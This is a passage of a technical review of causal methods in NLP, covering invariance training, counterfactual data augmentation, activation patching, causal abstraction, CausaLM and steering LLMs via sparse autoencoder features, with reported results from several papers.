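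In practice they penalised miscalibration in each training environment. Accuracy on microscope images of tissue from an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the ordinary network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across runs. Accuracy in judging the toxicity of online comments across demographic groups rose from 63.7% to 80.4%. But recalibrating the finished model on pooled data, without regard to the groups, brought it to 77.0%, so most of that gain evidently did not come from comparing environments.

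Toxicity classifiers also serve as filters. An LLM writes several replies, and the filter keeps one it classifies as harmless. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), including Feder, point out in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* that users' prompts can lead the LLM to produce text quite unlike the filter's training data. If toxic posts on a forum tend to contain grammatical errors, a filter trained on that forum's posts may let through toxic text from an LLM that writes grammatically.

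They created this case by having GPT-3 insert grammatical mistakes into toxic comments for training and into harmless ones for testing. The ordinary filter classified 6% of the test comments correctly. The best filter trained to be invariant to grammatical correctness reached 16%, still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

They then tested filters trained on news-site comments against text GPT-3 wrote in response to varied prompts. Three invariance methods, each tried with several ways of dividing the training data into environments, did not significantly improve on ordinary training. One combination of method and division did better on one of the two sets of prompts, but only after the team tuned the strength of its penalty on samples of the text the filter would have to screen. A company with labeled samples of that text could also train the filter on them.

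### The case for ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already found the same pattern in images. They trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets to compare ordinary training, which only minimises the average error, with eight methods designed for unfamiliar data. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best of the other methods 67.2%. They tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat ordinary training's average by more than one point with any of them. *ERM++* (2023) reports that further tuning put ordinary training ahead of all recent competing methods on the same benchmark.

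In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in the training data but not in the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used this dataset to compare ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which seeks features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. When they chose the settings using data from the test domain, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. An invariance method can thus help when a clear shortcut changes between environments, but it needs the right settings, and the training data may not be enough to find them.

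Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results do not refute earlier work. Their ordinary training included heavy data augmentation, such as random cropping and changes of colour, and they suggest that augmentation helps with unfamiliar data if the practitioner is "lucky" enough to cancel the spurious correlations. CATO is an attempt to do this with a causal graph instead of relying on luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's evidence is therefore stronger against invariance penalties than against well-chosen counterfactual texts.

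### When counterfactual texts backfire

The evidence against training on counterfactual texts comes mostly from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators create the counterfactual texts by slightly editing a sentence so that the correct answer changes. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that adding pairs of original and edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples, and could make models less robust to difficult cases.

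Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such data can fail to make models more robust. Suppose an annotator changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". Only the verb differs, so a model learns to rely on verbs and may miss a change from "two" to "three". The model can't distinguish a legitimate feature that annotators never edit from a spurious one. Joshi and He show that, in a simple linear model, augmentation performs worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the legitimate signal.

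Their experiments support this. A model trained on edits that only inserted words got 55.0% right on edits that changed a negation, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples got 69.3%. Counterfactual data also strengthened an existing shortcut, because annotators often used words such as "not" to create contradictions. On a test where those words were misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

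More varied edits improved accuracy on unfamiliar data, even with the amount of data held fixed. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) instead adds training constraints so that models use more than the edited words, and reports gains of 1.0% to 5.9%.

These failures apply less directly to CATO, which changes the style and keeps the label. If its rewrites are accurate, they break the link between style and diagnosis without teaching the model to focus on any one symptom. The rewrites could still do harm if the LLM dropped a symptom whenever it imitated a terse doctor.

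In the survey, Feder and colleagues cite Joshi and He and concede that counterfactual texts can introduce new shortcuts, since an annotator who isn't allowed to use negation can fall into another habit. They also concede that invariance methods may need data from a very large number of environments. They cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz only for the term "domain generalization" and do not discuss how well ordinary training works. Wald and colleagues do discuss this, and call Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view of the field "sobering".

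### Whether larger models still need the help

Joshi and He also found an early sign that better pretraining might make counterfactual data unnecessary. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on more text, and tested both on a second, unfamiliar inference dataset. When trained on ordinary examples, BERT scored 59.7% and RoBERTa 73.8%. Adding counterfactual examples changed the scores much less, raising BERT's by half a point and lowering RoBERTa's by almost four.

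A plausible reason is that a larger corpus contains more of the rare texts that contradict a shortcut, much as records from many hospitals would. More text does not help if the shortcut holds throughout it. Feder's robustness experiments offer little evidence of how much a larger corpus helps, because most of the classifiers were BERT-sized or smaller. As an exception, the CATO team tested GPT-3 on the search for private details. It scored 77.2 at the original hospital and 64.0 elsewhere, two to three points below the much smaller PubMedBERT in both settings. But PubMedBERT had an advantage because it was trained on biomedical text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

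GPT-3.5 in effect failed an invariance test when Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of two nursing candidates, but much stronger models have appeared since. To find out whether a current model still relies on shortcuts, a tester could give it the same patient's record written in several hospitals' styles. An LLM's answer can change by chance between runs, so the tester would have to run each version many times and check whether the diagnosis varies more between styles than between runs of the same version.

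## Explaining by concepts or by internal mechanisms

Giving a model the same patient's record written in several hospitals' styles would show whether style changes the diagnosis, but not how. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain how by studying the model's internal components. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) describe the field as a search for the causal graph inside a network. They write that early causal work mostly changed a model's inputs, while current work has mostly looked for the internal components responsible for its output.

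### Effects that pass through a component

A *mediator* is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. In a network it can be a neuron, a layer, or a direction in the space of activations. Researchers measure its role by *activation patching*. Suppose a classifier gives a review with a rude waiter 2 stars and the same review with a friendly waiter 4. The researcher runs the classifier on the friendly version and saves one component's activation, then runs it on the rude version with the saved activation pasted in. If the score rises from 2 to 3.5, the component's *indirect effect* is 1.5:

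IE = m(x, do(Z = z′)) − m(x),

where x is the rude review, Z the component, z′ the pasted activation and m the score. The effect of service as a whole is 2, so much of it can travel through this one component.

Knowing the internal mechanism helps a developer who wants to edit the model, and may also help predict how the model will behave on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request, either because the request is toxic or because it mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. A concept test could also distinguish between these explanations, but only if someone thought to test for mentions of groups. Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody listed beforehand, but Mueller and colleagues class them as correlational, meaning that finding a feature does not establish that the model uses it.

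Patching also has limits. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that patching misses overdetermined causes. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, disabling one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. It is also possible for A to affect B and B to affect C without A affecting C. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) warn of hidden interactions between components that patching is supposed to assess individually.

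### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test called *causal abstraction*. The researcher writes a simple causal model of what the network might be computing, then checks whether changes inside the network have the effects the simple model predicts.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network determines whether the service was good (s) and whether the room was quiet (q), each 1 or 0, and then computes 1 + 2s + q. A review of a rude waiter in a quiet room should score 2, and one of a friendly waiter in a noisy room should score 3. In an *interchange intervention*, the researcher copies the activation that supposedly represents service from the second review's run into the first's. If the hypothesis is right, the network should combine friendly service with a quiet room and give 4 stars, a score that neither review received. If it gives 3, the copied activation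 probably carries the whole score instead of service alone.

Repeating this over many pairs gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of cases where the network's output matches the prediction. A high share is much better evidence of a mechanism than a single component's effect, because the hypothesis could have failed in many ways. But someone still has to propose the hypothesis. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of four tasks and five models for comparing methods that find causal pathways and variables inside networks.

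### Why study concepts at all

Feder and Geiger both co-wrote *CEBaB*, which argues for explaining models through concepts in the text. One reason is that an intervention inside a network can create an implausible state. In the interchange above, one activation comes from a review with a friendly waiter and the others from a review with a rude one. Perhaps no real review would produce that combination. If so, the output may reveal little about how the classifier treats real reviews. The other reason is that neurons and directions are hard to tie to real-world concepts. A job applicant wants to know whether gender affected the decision, and an answer about a direction in layer 15 is useful only if someone can show that the direction represents gender.

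In their survey, Feder and colleagues treat both approaches as causal inference on the model, with the text as the cause, the prediction as the outcome and the internal nodes as mediators. The concept effect is then the total effect, and mechanistic work divides it among the paths through the model. Neither can replace the other. If one component raises a score by a point when an applicant is a woman and another lowers it by a point, the total effect of gender is zero, and an auditor who measured only the total would find no bias. A developer who then removed one of the components for an unrelated reason would create a bias.

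### CausaLM: making a representation forget

In 2021, text generators were still poor at changing one concept in a text without changing the rest. Feder, Nadav Oved, Uri Shalit and Roi Reichart therefore proposed *CausaLM*, which changes the model's representation of the text instead. Like mechanistic work, it intervenes inside the network, but it targets a concept that people can name.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a person's gender affects a classifier that reads a sentence and predicts the person's mood. The analyst first draws a causal graph and decides which other concepts might be confounded with gender, here race. A copy of BERT then continues its original training, which consists of filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another, with two small classifiers attached. One predicts race and the other gender. Training adjusts BERT to minimise

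L = L(words) + L(next sentence) + L(race) − λ · L(gender),

where each L is the error on a task and λ sets the weight of the last one. The gender classifier itself learns to make as few errors as possible, but the minus sign pushes BERT towards representations on which it fails. The race term keeps information about race in place. Without it, BERT might discard race along with gender, and the analyst would attribute the effect of both to gender.

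Finally, the analyst trains one mood classifier on the original representation and another on the altered one, runs both on the same sentences, and averages the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities.

To test the method, the team generated 33,738 sentences from templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he" gives an exact counterfactual, so they could measure the true effect. They made three versions of the data, with different correlations between gender and mood:

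| Correlation of gender with mood | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.020 |
| 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.076 |
| 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.057 |

Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all the moods, so an effect of 0.210 means changing the gender moved about 10 percentage points of probability from some moods to others. CausaLM's estimates were close to the true effect in every row. INLP deletes gender without protecting race, and its estimates were at least twice the true effect. The team suggest the missing protection may be why.

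The comparison with ConExp, the plain difference of averages, is less informative than it looks. In the top row, gender has almost no correlation with mood, so confounding can hardly explain why ConExp is only 0.020. More likely, ConExp is low because it averages the predictions before comparing them, so opposite changes in different sentences can cancel out, while the true effect adds up the absolute change in each sentence.

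Absolute differences also cause a problem for CausaLM, because retraining changes some predictions for reasons unrelated to the concept, and these changes can't cancel either. This may be why CausaLM estimated the effect of race at 0.046 in the version with almost no correlation, when the true effect was 0.014. The columns also measure different things, since the true effect comes from switching gender and CausaLM's estimate comes from removing it. A classifier without information about gender might well give a prediction between the ones for Sara and Dan. The close agreement on these templates is therefore encouraging, but partly due to luck.

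### Steering an LLM to study its readers

The texts in Feldman and colleagues' 2026 paper are instead meant for experiments on people. Feder and his co-authors use a model's internals to write them, which makes interpretability a tool for causal inference about the world.

They begin with texts that people have labelled, for instance as civil or uncivil, and look for features of a sparse autoencoder that distinguish the two groups. A researcher picks the features that look meaningful. An LLM then writes a reply to each text while the researchers *steer* it, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations:

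a′ = a + α · ‖a‖ · d.

Here a is the activation at one word, ‖a‖ is its length, d is the feature's direction, and α is the strength of the push. Varying α makes the feature weaker or stronger in the replies.

Feldman and colleagues warn that steering is "rarely 'surgical'", as one of their examples shows. A resident asks the council to ban leaf blowers, and the LLM replies as a council member while the researchers strengthen a feature for insults. With α = 0, the reply is polite and supports the ban. With α = 0.2, it is still polite but opposes the ban, and with α = 0.5, it insults the resident. Some of this may be chance variation between replies. But if insulting replies generally oppose the speaker more, readers who find them uncivil may be reacting to the opposition. Randomly assigning replies to readers does not solve this, because the insults and the opposition occur in the same text.

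Adjusting for a full embedding of the reply would violate positivity: in their tests, embeddings predicted almost perfectly whether a reply had a high or low level of the feature. They remove this information by *residualization*, which means predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment and keeping only what is left over:

x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − (prediction of xⱼ from T),

where T is 1 for replies with a high level of the feature and 0 for those with a low level. A cruder version drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the replies vary most, because much of the information about the treatment is concentrated there.

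They prove that the error from imperfect controls is at most 2Lδ, where δ limits how much the other aspects of the replies still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to those aspects. (Their proof gives a tighter bound, Lδ.) The guarantee is useful only if δ is small, and residualization does not ensure that. When T has only two values, predicting a number from T means using that number's average in each group. Subtracting those averages removes the average difference in insults, but it also removes the average difference in opposition to the ban, which the researcher needed to adjust for.

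For the simulations, the team generated 607,500 texts with three LLMs and computed artificial outcomes with a true average effect of 5. These are the average errors:

| LLM | Full embedding | Each number residualized | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Both versions removed most of the error, but the remaining error was still 20% to 32% of the effect. The table covers only features that responded reasonably well to steering. For features that responded less well, residualizing each number gave an average error of 379 for Qwen, evidently because some estimates were far off, while dropping the first component gave 0.80.

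The team computed the outcomes from the residualized embeddings instead of having people read the replies. In those embeddings, the two groups already have nearly the same averages, so the simulated outcomes contained little of the confounding that steering can cause. The results are good evidence that residualization repairs the positivity problem, but they don't show whether it would separate the effect of insults on real readers from the effect of opposition. An experimenter could check this by asking some readers to rate how strongly each reply opposes the speaker and adjusting for those ratings directly.

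### Which counterfactual claims can anyone check?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) agree with Feder that interpretability needs causal reasoning, but they are more doubtful about how much the evidence can support. One of the six authors, Dhanya Sridhar, also worked on Feder's survey. The paper sorts claims by the "ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which runs from associations through the effects of interventions to counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from one level of the ladder does not justify a claim at a higher level.

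If steering a model along a direction makes it refuse more requests, for example, this is sound evidence that the direction can control refusals. It does not prove that the model has an internal variable for refusal, since the direction may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues would want the direction to work on other kinds of data and, ideally, to pass a test of causal abstraction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, which they attribute more to the field's loose vocabulary than to its findings.

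They think counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their concern is how to interpret the result of rerunning a prompt with a changed activation, which anyone with access to the network can do. A counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed, and the changed activation has to correspond to the concept in question. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can recover only a blend of the two.

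Joshi and colleagues do not apply this objection to Feder's work, but it seems to affect some parts of that work more than others. Comparing a classifier's outputs on two given texts is safe because both outputs can be observed. It is more doubtful that the second text is what the author would have written if one concept had been different. *CEBaB*'s paid editors and the known equations behind *LIBERTy* provide the kind of supervision that can check this claim. A hospital that used an LLM to rewrite its patients' notes would usually have neither.

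The weak point in Feldman and colleagues' approach is how they name features. They define the treatment as the feature's measured intensity, which is safe enough, but they take the description "Marxism" for one feature from Neuronpedia, a public database of such labels. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure. An experiment with the steered texts could therefore estimate a feature's effect correctly even if the researcher mislabels the feature.

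### A causal graph of the model's own predictions

The graphs in Feder's work usually come from an expert and describe how the world produces texts, with arrows from concepts to text to prediction. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues instead infer a graph from the LLM's behaviour, with arrows from text to concepts to prediction. These concepts are what the LLM detects in the text, and the graph is meant to show how the LLM combines them.

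The LLM first classifies a set of texts and lists concepts that distinguish the classes. It then notes which concepts each text contains and which classes they support. The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts, so the LLM also writes chains of counterfactuals. For example, it might rewrite "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to remove the sensitivity to light, which it had counted as evidence of migraine. A program accepts the rewrite only if the LLM's new annotation shows the intended change and no more than one or two others. A causal discovery algorithm then builds the graph from the accepted texts, inferring its arrows from patterns of statistical dependence.

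Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On synthetic descriptions of symptoms, the three models listed similar concepts but had different graphs. On real film reviews, even the concepts differed.

Nobody knows the true graph of an LLM's reasoning, so the team tested whether the concepts with arrows into the prediction predicted it well. For Gemini's diagnoses, a simple classifier using those concepts was right 67% of the time, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts. Across all three models and three tasks, the advantage was 2 to 8 percentage points. That average is easy to beat because it includes very small sets. Predictive accuracy is also only evidence of association, since a concept could predict the diagnosis well without influencing it. The same LLM also writes the counterfactuals, annotates them and judges whether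 they are acceptable, which the team acknowledge is a concern.

If the method holds up, it could suggest concepts that an analyst had not thought to test, which would help with the problem of the incomplete list in Feder's approach. It probably could not supply the graph that his methods need. To estimate the effect of gender on a hiring model, an analyst has to know whether gender affects education among real applicants, and a graph of how the LLM connects the two may only reproduce the LLM's assumptions. The arrows from concepts to the prediction in the LLM's graph are easier to check. People could edit texts so that only one of those concepts changes, run the LLM on both versions of each text, and count how often the prediction changes.
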